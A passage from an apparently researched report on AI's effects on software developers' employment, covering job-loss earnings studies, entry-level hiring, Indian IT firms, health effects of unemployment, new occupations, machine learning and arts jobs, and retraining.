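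Other workers find that their old occupation now requires skills they don't have. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, attribute 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. They measured how much the computer and software skills listed in job advertisements changed in each occupation between 2007 and 2017, then compared the earnings of people who lost jobs in fast-changing and slow-changing occupations. Their summary, *Technological change and the consequences of job loss*, adds that the result comes from people who left the fast-changing occupations for jobs that still used their old skills but paid less.

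A developer who has never directed coding agents could be in this position, and could perhaps learn to direct them. But Braxton and Taska studied a decade in which employers asked for more software skills. If AI instead makes a skill worthless, training won't restore its value, and their estimate may be too low.

A Goldman Sachs study of more than 20,000 Americans is more encouraging for programmers. Over ten years, the earnings of people who lost jobs to technology grew by nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who never lost a job, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects*. Young, college-educated and urban workers, a description that fits many programmers, had total losses about half as large as others displaced by technology. But these workers recovered by moving into more analytical jobs, which AI may now affect too.

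Losses also vary widely around the average. Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusters and Casualties*, compared people of the same age, sex and education who had lost jobs at the same firm. Some lost almost nothing because they quickly changed industry, occupation or region, while others had catastrophic losses. A flat payment equal to the average loss would therefore give some people far more than they lost and others far less.

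### Slow decline

Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, followed Swedes from 1985, when they were 25 to 36, until 2013. They counted an occupation as declining if its American counterpart had shrunk by more than 25 percent since the mid-1980s. Declining occupations included typists, office telephone operators and machine fitters. Using American data helped them separate occupational decline from events specific to Sweden.

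People who started in these occupations earned about 5 percent less over the next 28 years than similar people elsewhere. They earned about 2 percent less than people in similar occupations and industries. A 5 percent loss over 28 years adds up to 1.4 years' pay, less than half the lifetime loss in Pennsylvania. For the median American developer, a 5 percent loss would be about $6,800 a year, and a 25 percent loss would be $34,000.

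The Swedish and American results conflict less than they appear to, because the Swedish average includes everyone who began in the occupation, whether or not they lost a job. If a fifth of them had lost 25 percent of their earnings and the rest had lost nothing, the average loss would also be 5 percent.

A slow decline causes fewer dismissals because much of the reduction can come from retirement and reduced hiring. If 4 percent of an occupation's workers leave voluntarily each year and employers replace none of them, the occupation shrinks by a third in ten years without dismissals (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66). To halve it in two years at the same departure rate, employers must dismiss about 42 percent of the original workforce. In a slow decline, workers can also look for their next job while they still have a salary, and they don't all compete for the same local vacancies at once.

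The lowest-paid third of workers in each declining occupation lost more, 8 to 11 percent of their earnings. Edin and colleagues explain this with the example of typists, who find new jobs easily if they would also make good cashiers but struggle to move if they would be poor at both jobs. The weakest programmers may have the same problem.

Sweden's strong unions and retraining programmes may have kept the losses down. But the same economists had earlier found similarly modest average losses in the United States, though with less precision.

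### Which pattern fits programming?

So far, programming looks more like a slow decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers have mostly hired fewer beginners rather than dismissing staff. The total number of developers has even grown.

But an occupation's existing workers may not do well even when it grows. In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues used patent text to distinguish technologies that replace workers from those that help them. The helpful technologies raised employment and total pay in an occupation but predicted lower earnings growth for its older and highly paid workers. A senior developer could therefore lose from AI even while firms hire more developers, if newcomers who learned with AI can do what used to take long experience.

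The Swedish occupations also had three decades to shrink. If coding agents became able to replace most of a team within a year or two, too few programmers would retire in time to prevent layoffs, and the losses would be closer to those in Pennsylvania. They would be worse in a recession, when firms tend to cut jobs and few are hiring.

### People who never get hired

When firms adjust by hiring less, the loss falls on people who do not yet have a job. The best evidence about them comes from graduates who entered the job market in recessions. *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, 2012) found that Canadian men who graduated in a typical recession earned about 9 percent less at first. The gap closed after about ten years, as they moved from poorly paying employers to better ones. If it closed at a steady pace, the total loss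 was a little under half a year's pay. *The Long-Term Labor Market Consequences of Graduating from College in a Bad Economy* (Kahn, 2010) found more lasting losses among American men who graduated around the recession of the early 1980s.

These graduates recovered partly because the recession ended and good employers started hiring again. If AI permanently eliminates entry-level programming jobs, there may be no such recovery within programming. But a recession hurts nearly every occupation, whereas a computer science graduate who can't find a programming job may still find a good one in another field.

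Students are already choosing other subjects. Undergraduate enrolment in American computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12 percent in autumn 2026, and over two years these programmes lost 18 percent of their undergraduates and 27 percent of their graduate students (Business Standard, *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs*, 2026). AI may not be the only reason, particularly for graduate courses, which depend heavily on foreign students who need visas.

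A student who would have struggled to find programming work can avoid much of the loss by switching fields early. People who enrolled in about 2022 had less warning and have already paid for their degrees. They are also hard to compensate, because unemployment benefits usually depend on past earnings and nobody can show which graduates firms would have hired without AI.

Students can overreact, too. American universities awarded about 59,000 bachelor's degrees in computing in 2004 but only about 38,000 in 2009, after the dot-com crash put students off. Demand for developers then boomed. If the same happens again, the students who stay in computer science now could do very well.

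### Where would senior developers come from?

A firm that stops hiring junior developers saves money now but may later find too few experienced ones to hire. Each firm has a reason to leave the training to others, since a developer can move to a competitor once trained. The industry as a whole could then train too few people, even though every firm would benefit from a larger supply of experienced developers.

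For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed six senior engineers and eight students or recent graduates in South Korea. They conclude that seniors now give AI the small bug fixes and routine features that once taught beginners the trade, so beginners lose what they call productive struggle. Psychologists have found that people often understand a method better if they first try a problem and fail, so work that AI makes easy may teach less. Yu and Moon say students can't simply opt out, because using AI has become normal in university courses.

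The interviews make this mechanism plausible but can't show how common it is. Yu and Moon recruited all 14 people through their own networks. The juniors had not started their careers, so they could describe their studies but not what they had missed at work. The study also didn't test whether people who learn with AI become worse engineers.

A temporary fall in hiring would cause a smaller shortage of senior developers than you might expect from the argument. Suppose developers work for 30 years, the first six as juniors. If firms hire 20 percent fewer beginners for five years and then return to normal, the number of seniors eventually falls by about 4 percent (5 × 0.2 ÷ 24). If the cut is permanent, the number falls by 20 percent, but the full drop takes 30 years.

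Higher pay for seniors would give firms a reason to start training people again, though training a new senior would take about six years. If AI can do seniors' work by then, there will be no shortage of seniors, but fewer people will have programming careers. The argument is strongest if AI replaces beginners but can't replace experts for a long time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that it may currently work this way, because AI is better at written-down knowledge than at what people learn from experience.

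### Programmers in India

American employment figures leave out many of the people who write software for American companies. India's technology industry employed about 5.8 million people in the year to March 2025, according to its trade association, Nasscom. Much of the industry sells programming, testing and maintenance to firms in richer countries, often priced by the number of people assigned to the work. If AI lets a team of ten do the work of twenty, clients can demand a much lower price.

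The largest employers have moved in different directions. Tata Consultancy Services reported 613,069 employees in June 2025 and 582,163 that December, a fall of 5 percent. In July it announced about 12,000 job cuts, which its chief executive attributed to mismatched skills rather than to AI. Infosys, its main Indian rival, grew from about 324,000 employees to 337,000 over the same period. Foreign companies employ well over a million people in their Indian offices, and some have moved work there from richer countries. These figures show pressure on one large firm, but not a collapse of the industry.

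Low pay gives Indian programmers some protection from being replaced by AI. Large Indian firms have long paid many new engineering graduates around $4,000 a year. The company that He and colleagues studied spent the equivalent of more than $10,000 a year per developer on its main AI tool. To save money at that price, the tool would have to do the work of at least two or three Indian beginners, but it would have to do only a small part of one American developer's work. But the price of a given amount of AI work has been falling quickly, so this protection may not last.

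Compensation is a bigger problem for Indian programmers than for Americans. If a bank in New York saves money because it needs fewer contractors in Bangalore, the compensation test counts the bank's gain against the contractors' loss. But the American government, which can tax the bank, has no obligation to pay the contractors. The Indian government can't tax most of the gain, has millions of poorer citizens to help, and has no general system of unemployment insurance. Even if rich countries fully compensated their own programmers, many of those who lost would get nothing.

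### Health and happiness

Losing a job can shorten a person's life. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, linked the earnings of Pennsylvania workers to death records. Among men with long service who lost their jobs in a mass layoff, the death rate was 50 to 100 percent higher than expected in the following year and still 10 to 15 percent higher twenty years later. If that increase continued, it would shorten the life expectancy of a man who lost his job in middle age by 1 to 1.5 years. Few men of that age die in any one year, so even a doubled death rate in the first year meant only a few extra deaths per thousand.

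Men who lost more income also had larger increases in mortality, which suggests that money could prevent some of the deaths, though probably not all. Even in Sweden, which has public health care and generous benefits, *Does Job Loss Shorten Life?* (Eliason and Storrie, 2009) found that men's mortality rose by 44 percent in the four years after their workplace closed, though it found no overall increase among women. Programmers are richer and better educated than most of the workers in these studies, so the effect on them may be smaller.

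People who become unemployed become much less satisfied with their lives, and being unemployed contributes much more to the drop than the lost income does. Winkelmann and Winkelmann (1998) found this in *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* by following the same Germans over several years, so the result doesn't merely reflect that unhappy people are more likely to lose jobs.

The classic description of this loss comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed around 1930 and left most families without work. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda, with Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel, studied the village in the winter of 1931–32. The villagers had plenty of free time but did less with it. They borrowed about half as many library books as before, although the library had stopped charging for loans. Men walked slowly, stood about in the street and could hardly say how they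 had spent the day. Jahoda later argued that, besides pay, a job provides a timetable, contact with people outside the family, a shared purpose, status and regular activity.

Marienthal was also very poor, so it is hard to separate the effects of lacking work from those of lacking money. The researchers found that the families with the lowest incomes were the most likely to become apathetic. A programmer with savings and a good severance payment is in a very different financial position.

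*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022) separated the effect of work from the effect of money. Hussam and colleagues divided 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh into three groups. One group got paid work, another got the same amount of money without work, and the third got neither. Work improved well-being much more than money alone, and 66 percent of those with jobs were willing to continue for a time without pay. This is good evidence that work can have value beyond income, but the refugees had very little else to do, so the benefit may be smaller for former developers, who have more ways to fill a day.

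### Is it the lack of work that hurts?

Most retired people don't suffer from being out of work in the way unemployed people do. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014), in *Changing Identity*, studied Germans who moved directly from unemployment into retirement. Their daily lives changed little, since they had no job before or after, but their life satisfaction rose sharply. People who retired from a job showed no such change. The most likely explanation is the change in status, since society expects unemployed people, but not pensioners, to be working.

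Unemployed people also seem to feel better day to day than their low life satisfaction would suggest. Knabe and colleagues (2010), in *Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day*, asked employed and unemployed Germans how they had felt during each part of the previous day. Unemployed people felt worse than employed people during similar activities, but spent more time on enjoyable ones. Averaged over the day, the two groups felt about equally good, even though the unemployed were much less satisfied with their lives.

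Lack of choice probably matters as well as status. Swedes who win large lottery prizes tend to work somewhat less and report higher life satisfaction years later, but they cut their hours voluntarily and had extra money. Unemployed people usually don't choose whether or when to stop working, and many must keep applying for jobs to receive benefits, which exposes them to repeated rejection.

If status is the main problem, the harm could shrink as more programmers lose their jobs. *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (Clark, 2003) found that unemployment hurt British people less where many others were unemployed too. But retirement is respectable partly because it follows a working life. Employers have stopped hiring younger developers, and a 24-year-old who has never found a programming job can't call herself retired as a 60-year-old developer can.

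## Could new jobs in machine learning and the arts replace the lost ones?

The American economy has created new kinds of jobs at a rate that would absorb displaced programmers if AI automated little else. Machine learning uses many of their skills, but it employs less than a third as many Americans as software development, and AI is becoming able to do its tasks too. In the arts, customers may care that a person made the work. But few artists earn a living from their art, and image and text generators have already replaced some of their freelance work.

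### How economists find new jobs in the census

Americans describe their jobs to the census in their own words. Census Bureau staff sort the answers into a few hundred occupations using an index of about 35,000 job titles. If a title that isn't in the index keeps coming up, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) compares successive editions of the index to find new work, meaning titles that an earlier edition did not contain. "Artificial intelligence specialist" appeared in 2000, "sommelier" in 2010 and "cybersecurity analyst" in 2018. The paper does not count rewordings such as "software applications developer", since "software developer" was already in the index.

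A job title enters the index when the job becomes common, which can be long after someone first does it. Orville and Wilbur Wright listed themselves as bicycle merchants in the 1900 census and as inventors of aeroplanes in the 1910 census, but "airplane designer" entered the index only in 1950. Many new titles are for specialities within old trades, such as electricians who install solar panels.

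Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60 percent of Americans in 2018 worked in job titles added since 1940. That figure is probably too high. The public data count the workers in each broad occupation but not in each title, so the researchers assumed that every title in an occupation has the same number of workers. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, 5 percent of its workers count as doing new work, even if hardly anyone holds the new titles.

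The same economists later got access to confidential survey answers, which let them match each person's own description of their job to a title. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) found that 18.3 percent of workers between 2011 and 2023 had jobs introduced since 1970. The older method would have put the share at about a third.

In 1950, 7.2 percent of workers had jobs introduced since 1930. Both counts come to between 3.6 and 3.7 percent of workers per decade. With 158 million employees, that would be almost 6 million people every ten years, more than three times the number of software developers. But at a steady pace, new work would employ only about 1.2 million people after two years, and programmers would have to compete with everyone else for those jobs. The counts also don't measure net job creation, because they include people who moved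 from an old job title to a new one, such as an electrician who switches to solar panels.

### Inventions that assist and inventions that replace

To find out where new work comes from, Autor and colleagues compared the text of American patents with each occupation's tasks and job titles. They could class a patent as automation, augmentation or both. It was automation if it resembled the tasks that workers carry out. An automatic mail-processing machine, for example, does what mail handlers do. It was augmentation if it resembled the job titles, which indicate what the occupation provides. For example, a method for strengthening fingernails gives nail technicians something new to sell.

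Augmentation patents predicted which occupations gained new job titles, but automation patents did not. An occupation with 10 percent more exposure to augmentation gained an extra 0.36 percent in employment per decade, while one with 10 percent more exposure to automation lost 0.42 percent. Because inventors might be drawn to growing occupations, these estimates rely on inventions that followed from breakthroughs made two decades earlier. The estimates compare occupations within the same industry, so they cannot show whether technology raised employment overall.

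The balance between augmentation and automation seems to have become worse for workers. Between 1940 and 1980, 10 percent more augmentation added about 0.52 percent to an occupation's employment per decade, but between 1980 and 2018 it added only 0.28 percent. Between the same two periods, the loss from automation rose from 0.28 percent, which was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, to 0.51 percent. Autor and colleagues caution that their measures are too new to settle whether automation has sped up relative to augmentation.

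Software developers were among the occupations that quickly gained both jobs and new titles after 1980. Typists, secretaries and stenographers did the same between 1940 and 1980, but their numbers then fell relative to other occupations. So decades of growth do little to protect programmers, or any occupation they might move into. Coding agents fit both definitions, since they do tasks that programmers do and also let programmers offer more.

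### Who gets new work?

New work goes disproportionately to young and educated people. Workers under 30 are the most likely to have it and those aged 55 to 64 the least likely, even among people in similar occupations. People with advanced degrees are 2.9 percentage points more likely to have it than people who stopped after high school. This pattern favors programmers in general, though not older ones. It is less reassuring for recent graduates than it would have been in 2018, because employers are now hiring fewer of them for the kind of office jobs where much new work has appeared.

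New work pays slightly better than old. Autor and colleagues compared people with similar characteristics in the same occupation, industry and county, and found that those in new job titles earned about 1.8 percent more, or 3.8 percent if the title was linked to a technology. The premium was almost 5 percent for titles introduced after 2000 and had disappeared for titles from the 1970s, probably because new skills are scarce until other people learn them. This premium is too small to make up for losing a quarter of one's earnings, which was typical in the Pennsylvania layoffs. A displaced programmer's earnings will depend much more on which occupation they enter than on whether their job title is new.

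Some evidence suggests that governments can encourage new work. During the Second World War, the American government paid for large factories in certain counties. According to Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* (2026), the share of workers in new jobs was 0.35 percentage points higher in those counties than in similar ones by 1950, though there had been no difference in 1940. The effect is small for such a large investment, but the factories were built for the war rather than to create occupations. The same summary reports that people who had new work in 1940 were unusually likely to have new work in 1950, often of a different kind. Programmers, who have changed languages and tools many times, may have a similar advantage.

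### How many jobs are there in machine learning?

Machine learning engineers build software that learns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. They prepare the data, train a model, test it and keep it running at an acceptable cost. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has no separate category for them, so estimates of their number depend on how the job is defined.

In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimate that about 519,000 Americans were developing AI systems in March 2026. They trained a classifier to recognise job postings whose duties contribute directly to building AI, and found 331,445 of them in 2025, or 0.8 percent of all postings. To estimate the number of workers, they assumed that AI development makes up the same share of an occupation's workers as of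 its postings. Nobody has tested this assumption for AI jobs. The estimate also depends heavily on the definition of AI work, since the centre's earlier definition, which counted whole occupations, would have given nearly 28 million AI workers.

AI development would have to grow to more than four times its present size to employ all 1.7 million software developers in addition to its current workers. It would have to grow by a third to employ a tenth of them. Even that growth would create fewer new jobs than these figures suggest, because the two groups overlap. Software developer is one of the four most common occupations in the AI job postings, along with data scientist, data engineer and machine learning engineer. When a bank's developer starts building AI systems for the same bank, the number of AI workers rises by one without creating a job for anyone else.

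Official figures exist for two related occupations. WageDex's *Career Outlook* reproduces the figures for data scientists, and FOX 10 Phoenix's *The 10 fastest-growing jobs in America over the next decade* gives the projection for computer and information research scientists, who include many AI researchers.

| Occupation | American jobs | Median pay | Projected growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
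| Software developers | 1,717,800 | $135,980 | 10% (with testers) |
| Data scientists | 245,900 | about $120,000 | 33.5%, or about 82,000 jobs |
| Computer and information research scientists | about 38,500 | about $141,000 in 2024 | 21.8%, or 8,400 jobs |

The two smaller occupations are growing fast, but together they would add only about 90,000 jobs in a decade, enough for 5 percent of today's developers. The projection for data scientists also comes from an older round of forecasts, in which the Bureau expected developers' jobs to grow by 16 percent, according to O*NET's *National Employment Trends*. A year later, it expected jobs for developers and testers together to grow by only 10 percent.

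The median data scientist earns less than the median developer, so moving into this work doesn't guarantee a raise. A few AI researchers received offers worth tens of millions of dollars in 2025, but those offers aren't evidence of typical pay.

### Can programmers move across?

An experienced programmer already has many of the skills a machine learning engineer needs, such as writing and testing code, managing databases and keeping services running. The programmer may have to learn more statistics and linear algebra, and how to design an experiment that shows whether a model will work as well in use as it did in testing. The easiest way to enter the field is probably to build the software around a model that someone else has trained, which Rathinam and Kinoshita also count as AI development. Employers seem to want this. *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (Tech Times UK, 2026) quotes an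 economist at Indeed who sees firms looking for people who can fit AI tools into everyday work rather than build them from scratch.

A graduate who can't get a first programming job can't easily start in machine learning instead. Senior roles made up 71 percent of the growth in American software listings between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title, many of them also senior, made up 37 percent. *Redesigning Early-Career Tech Pathways in the Age of AI* (2026), by NPower, a charity that trains people for technology jobs, reports that employers want "early career" staff who already have two or three years of experience.

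Hiring is also weak overall. Rachitsky (2026) reports in *State of the tech job market* that American companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, down from 239,000 at the 2022 peak. So developers who want to move into AI are competing with each other for few openings.

Indeed Hiring Lab counted 822 different American job titles that mentioned AI in early 2026, up from 264 four years earlier, and 63 percent of them were outside the technology industry. These titles could be an early sign of the kind of new work that the census index records years later. But the figures count titles, not vacancies, and an employer can add "AI" to a title without changing the job.

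### Is AI automating machine learning too?

AI companies are trying to automate their own research. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents independently completed 46 percent of staff-assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that delivers models to users. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

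Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 percent of its research and development in August supports the same conclusion, but the company used its own models to rate the work. OpenAI's staff chose which tasks to give an agent, presumably ones they thought it could do. Neither figure means that Anthropic needs 26 percent fewer researchers or that OpenAI needs 46 percent fewer. Both companies may well hire more people if faster research makes each researcher more valuable.

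Moving into machine learning offers programmers little protection from automation, because the work is so similar to programming. Much of it consists of writing code, running it and checking a number, which is the kind of task AI agents learn fastest. Programmers could still make the move if AI never does more than half of their work, but they would have little need to. If AI learns to do all of it, machine learning engineers will probably need new occupations at the same time as programmers. People who understand the particular problems of hospitals or factories, and can judge whether an AI system solves them, may keep their jobs longer than people who train models.

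### Can the arts employ more people?

The National Endowment for the Arts counted about 2.4 million American artists in the years before the pandemic, but that figure includes designers and architects, who often have ordinary salaried jobs. Making a living is much harder for authors and musicians. A 2022 survey for Britain's Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society found that people who spent at least half of their working time on writing earned a median of £7,000 a year from it. Only about a fifth had no other earnings.

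Income from recorded music is even more unequal. According to Spotify, nearly 1,500 artists each generated more than $1 million in royalties from its service in 2024, while the artist ranked 100,000th generated about $6,000. Record companies and other rights holders take their share of these royalties before the artist is paid.

The economist Sherwin Rosen explained this pattern in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981). A recording costs about the same to make whether a thousand or ten million people hear it, so listeners can all choose their favourite performers instead of the next best. If 100,000 former programmers recorded albums, people would have no more time to listen, total spending on music would hardly change, and the average musician would earn less. Teaching the piano or playing at weddings is different, because each pupil or party needs someone to be there. These jobs could become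 more common if people get richer, but they rarely pay close to a developer's salary.

Generative AI has already reduced demand for some artists. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) studied the freelance website Upwork in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*. After image generators came out in 2022, freelancers who did design and image editing got 3.7 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 9.4 percent less than freelancers in less affected work. After ChatGPT came out, writers and editors got 2 percent fewer jobs and earned 5.2 percent less. Skilled freelancers also lost jobs and income.

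*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) found larger declines in job postings on another freelance platform, where postings for image creation fell by 17 percent relative to manual work after image generators appeared. Both studies stop in 2023, and the tools have improved greatly since. The studies also cover short jobs for clients who don't know the freelancer. These jobs are probably the easiest to replace, so losses among artists in general may have been smaller at the time.

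### Do people pay more for human work?

People seem to value art more if they believe a person made it. In *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (2023), Horton, White and Iyengar showed people pictures labelled as made by either a human or an AI. People thought the same picture was worth less money and had taken less skill when it was labelled as AI-made. The human-made pictures also seemed more creative when people compared them with AI ones. So a large supply of AI art might even raise the price of some human art.

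But these were opinions about what pictures were worth, and people who say they prefer human art might not pay extra for it. They would also need to know whether a person made it. Porter and Machery (2024) found in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry* that ordinary readers couldn't tell AI poems from those of famous poets, and on average liked the AI poems better. Ratings fell when readers learned that AI had written a poem. Artists would therefore need a label that buyers trust, or work that people can watch them do.

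Much commercial art doesn't benefit from this preference. A collector who buys a painting may care a lot about the painter, but a shop that needs a picture for a leaflet mostly wants it to be cheap and good enough. Such commissions support many illustrators while they try to sell more personal work.

### Ireland's basic income for artists

Ireland has tested whether public money can make the arts a more viable occupation. Its Basic Income for the Arts pilot began in 2022 and paid about 2,000 artists and arts workers €325 a week (€16,900 a year), whatever else they earned. The government chose them at random from more than 8,000 eligible applicants and surveyed about 1,000 of the others as a control group. Because the selection was random, later differences between the groups are probably due to the payments. The government also paid people well to complete the surveys, so very few dropped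 out.

After one year, recipients of Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts were spending eight more hours a week on their art than the control group, and €550 more a month on materials, equipment and other investments, according to the Government of Ireland's *Arts sector gathers to discuss status of the artist in Ireland*. RTÉ's *Minister publishes latest report on Basic Income for the Arts* puts the later gap in time spent on art at 11 hours a week, and reports that recipients rated their life satisfaction at 7 out of 10, compared with 6 in the control group.

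Sanders and Piggott (2026) report in *What happens when you give artists free money?* that recipients also earned about €500 a month more from the arts than the control group. Their income from other work was €280 lower and they received €100 less in benefits, so they were about €120 a month better off before counting the basic income itself. If they were still investing an extra €550 a month, their higher arts income would not have covered it. Some may also have won commissions that would otherwise have gone to artists outside the scheme. In that case, the scheme raised artists' earnings as a whole by less than the trial suggests.

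A similar programme in New York also gave artists more time for art, but it did not raise their earnings, while the Irish one seems to have helped recipients sell their work. The New York programme gave 2,400 artists $1,000 a month for 18 months. *Testing the Empirical Validity of the Work Preference Labor Supply Model* (2026) found that they worked 3.9 more hours a week on art and 2.4 fewer on other things, but earned less from both. The study compared recipients with similar artists instead of assigning the payments at random, so it is weaker evidence than the Irish trial.

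The Irish pilot cost €105 million, or just under €72 million after the government had collected extra tax and paid less in welfare. An official cost–benefit analysis, reported in the Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts pilot produced over €100 million*, found that society received €1.39 for every euro of that net cost. Almost €80 million of the roughly €100 million in benefits is an estimate of the value of recipients' greater well-being. Without it, the benefits would be about 28 cents per euro. Leaving it out entirely would be unfair, because most of the cost was money paid to the artists, who obviously valued it. But the €1.39 figure is doubtful if one can't put a price on life satisfaction.

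The government made the scheme permanent in its budget for 2026, with 2,000 places and possibly 2,200, according to Big Issue. Paying 2,000 people costs about €34 million a year, so paying 100,000 people the same amount would cost about €1.7 billion. Some of them would take up art because of the money, and Sanders and Piggott note that this could change who receives the payment and how well it works. The trial is good evidence that a modest income helps people who are already artists, but it did not test whether former programmers would enjoy being artists or find an audience.

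### Will people always have something to sell?

Machine learning and the arts are only two examples of where new jobs could appear, and the optimists' case doesn't depend on predicting the next occupation. Hardly anyone predicted that young women who would once have become switchboard operators would instead become secretaries in businesses that had never had one. Some economists go further and argue that people would have work even if AI were better than them at everything. Their argument relies on comparative advantage, which David Ricardo used in 1817 to explain why a country that is worse at making everything can still gain from trade.

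Suppose in one hour an AI system can either translate 20 pages or design one protein. A person can translate two pages in an hour or design one protein in 100 hours. The AI is better at both, but for every page it translates, it gives up a twentieth of a protein design, while the person gives up only one two-hundredth. If AI time is limited, it makes sense to use it for proteins and let people translate.

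This shows that people can find work, but not that they can live on it. Nobody will pay a person more for two pages than the AI would charge, so:

highest hourly wage = price of an hour of AI × (person's output per hour ÷ AI's output per hour)

In the example, the translator has a comparative advantage whatever an hour of AI costs, but the translator's hourly wage can't exceed a tenth of that price. If designing proteins is so valuable that an hour of AI costs $500, the translator can earn up to $50 an hour. At $150, the limit is $15, or about $30,000 for a full year's work. At $5, the limit is 50 cents.

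Human workers would refuse to work for 50 cents an hour because they have to eat, but AI systems have no such limit. In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026) simulated a freelance market with no minimum wage, where AI agents could take several jobs at once. When agents could see the previous winning prices, they undercut each other and prices kept falling. The simulation included no people, but a person who had to bid in such a market would struggle to earn a living.

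### Horses and computing power

In 1983, the economist Wassily Leontief argued that workers would become less important in production, just as horses did when farmers bought tractors. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Horses could still pull ploughs in 1960, and no doubt had a comparative advantage in something, but on most farms their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

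Unlike horses, people can learn new trades, own property and vote. They also buy things, so in principle they could keep working for each other as they do now and ignore AI. This seems to set a floor under their living standards. But they would still need land, energy and materials, and the owners of AI might bid up their prices. Each person would also be tempted to buy from machines because they are cheaper, even if everyone would be better off buying from other people.

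Optimists such as Noah Smith (*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, 2024) reply that computing power will remain limited and have ever more valuable uses, so an hour of AI would be too expensive to spend on much of what people do. But factories can make more chips. In the long run, competition should push the price of computing towards the cost of producing it, unless something like electricity runs short.

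*We Won't Be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models the long-run economy when computers can do all economically valuable work. In this model, a person's wage ends up equal to the cost of the computing that could reproduce their work. Wages need not be low, because imitating a skilled person might take a lot of computing, but they no longer rise with the economy as a whole, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

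In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank tasks by complexity and let machines take over increasingly complex ones. In their model, automation lowers wages by crowding people into the remaining tasks, while investment in machines and buildings raises wages by making people more productive at those tasks. Wages can rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines. But if there is a limit to the complexity of what people can do, wages collapse once machines reach it, and they can fall earlier if automation outpaces investment.

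### What would have to be true?

Optimists could be right if computing stays expensive, people keep finding tasks that AI can't do, or customers insist on human work. Any one of these would be enough, but it would have to support decent wages for well over a hundred million Americans, not just for a few chess champions and violinists.

Current prices don't show whether computing will be expensive enough to keep human pay high. The company that He and colleagues studied spent about $10,000 a year per developer on its main coding tool. If that much AI could do a developer's whole job, no employer would need to pay a person more than that to do it. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. If replacing a researcher took that much AI, researchers could still earn a very good salary. Neither amount of AI replaces anyone at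 present, and the price of a given level of AI ability has been falling fast, which favours the pessimists.

The share of people in new jobs was about as high per decade recently as in the middle of the twentieth century, which supports the optimists. But like the earlier recoveries from mechanisation, this happened when machines could not learn the new jobs. The share of American income going to workers also fell by about 6 percentage points between 2000 and 2020, even though work was plentiful.

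A preference for human work could support a surprising number of people. Suppose AI makes the economy ten times as large and people spend a tenth of their income on work they want done by humans, such as teaching, nursing, live music and sport. That spending would equal today's entire economic output. This requires the people with the money to share the preference and to spend their income rather than reinvest it in more machines. If most of the income goes to a small number of AI investors, a displaced programmer's wages as a music teacher will depend on how many lessons those investors, or the people they pay, want to buy.

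## Do retraining, wage insurance and job guarantees help displaced workers?

Retraining, wage insurance and guaranteed jobs have all helped some people who lost their work. But as governments have run them so far, none would restore much of a software developer's lost income. Most of these schemes also cover only people who have lost a job, whereas the main effect of AI on programmers so far is that firms hire fewer beginners.

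### When does retraining work?

Many of the bills introduced in Congress to protect workers from AI would create training programmes, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). But general government training has a weak record. In the National JTPA Study, which began in 1987, researchers randomly chose which of about 20,000 applicants got access to the main federal training programme. Over the next 30 months, women with access earned about 10 percent more than women without it, and men about 5 percent more, but applicants under 22 gained nothing.

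In a later trial of that programme's successor, one group of jobseekers could get money for courses, while a second could get only career advice and job-search help. The first group earned no more than the second over the following 30 months. But many people in the second group found training elsewhere, so the trial doesn't show that the courses were useless.

Training works better when it prepares people for jobs that particular employers are trying to fill. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) examined randomised trials of programmes that screen applicants, teach them skills for one industry and work closely with its employers. Participants' earnings rose by 12 to 34 percent, mainly because they moved into better-paid occupations. But they had started on low pay, and the programmes turned away many applicants who seemed unlikely to succeed. Several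 programmes also trained people for computer support jobs, which AI may now affect.

An experienced developer gives up more pay by going back to college than a lower-paid worker does. Among displaced workers in Washington State, a year of community college raised later earnings by about 9 percent for men and 13 percent for women, and most of the gain came from technical, maths and science courses. Suppose a former developer can take an $80,000 job now or study for a year and then earn 10 percent more. The year of study costs $80,000 in lost pay and adds $8,000 a year afterwards, so it takes ten years to break even, before counting fees. That could make sense at 35, but someone who started at 58 would not break even until 69.

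### Trade Adjustment Assistance

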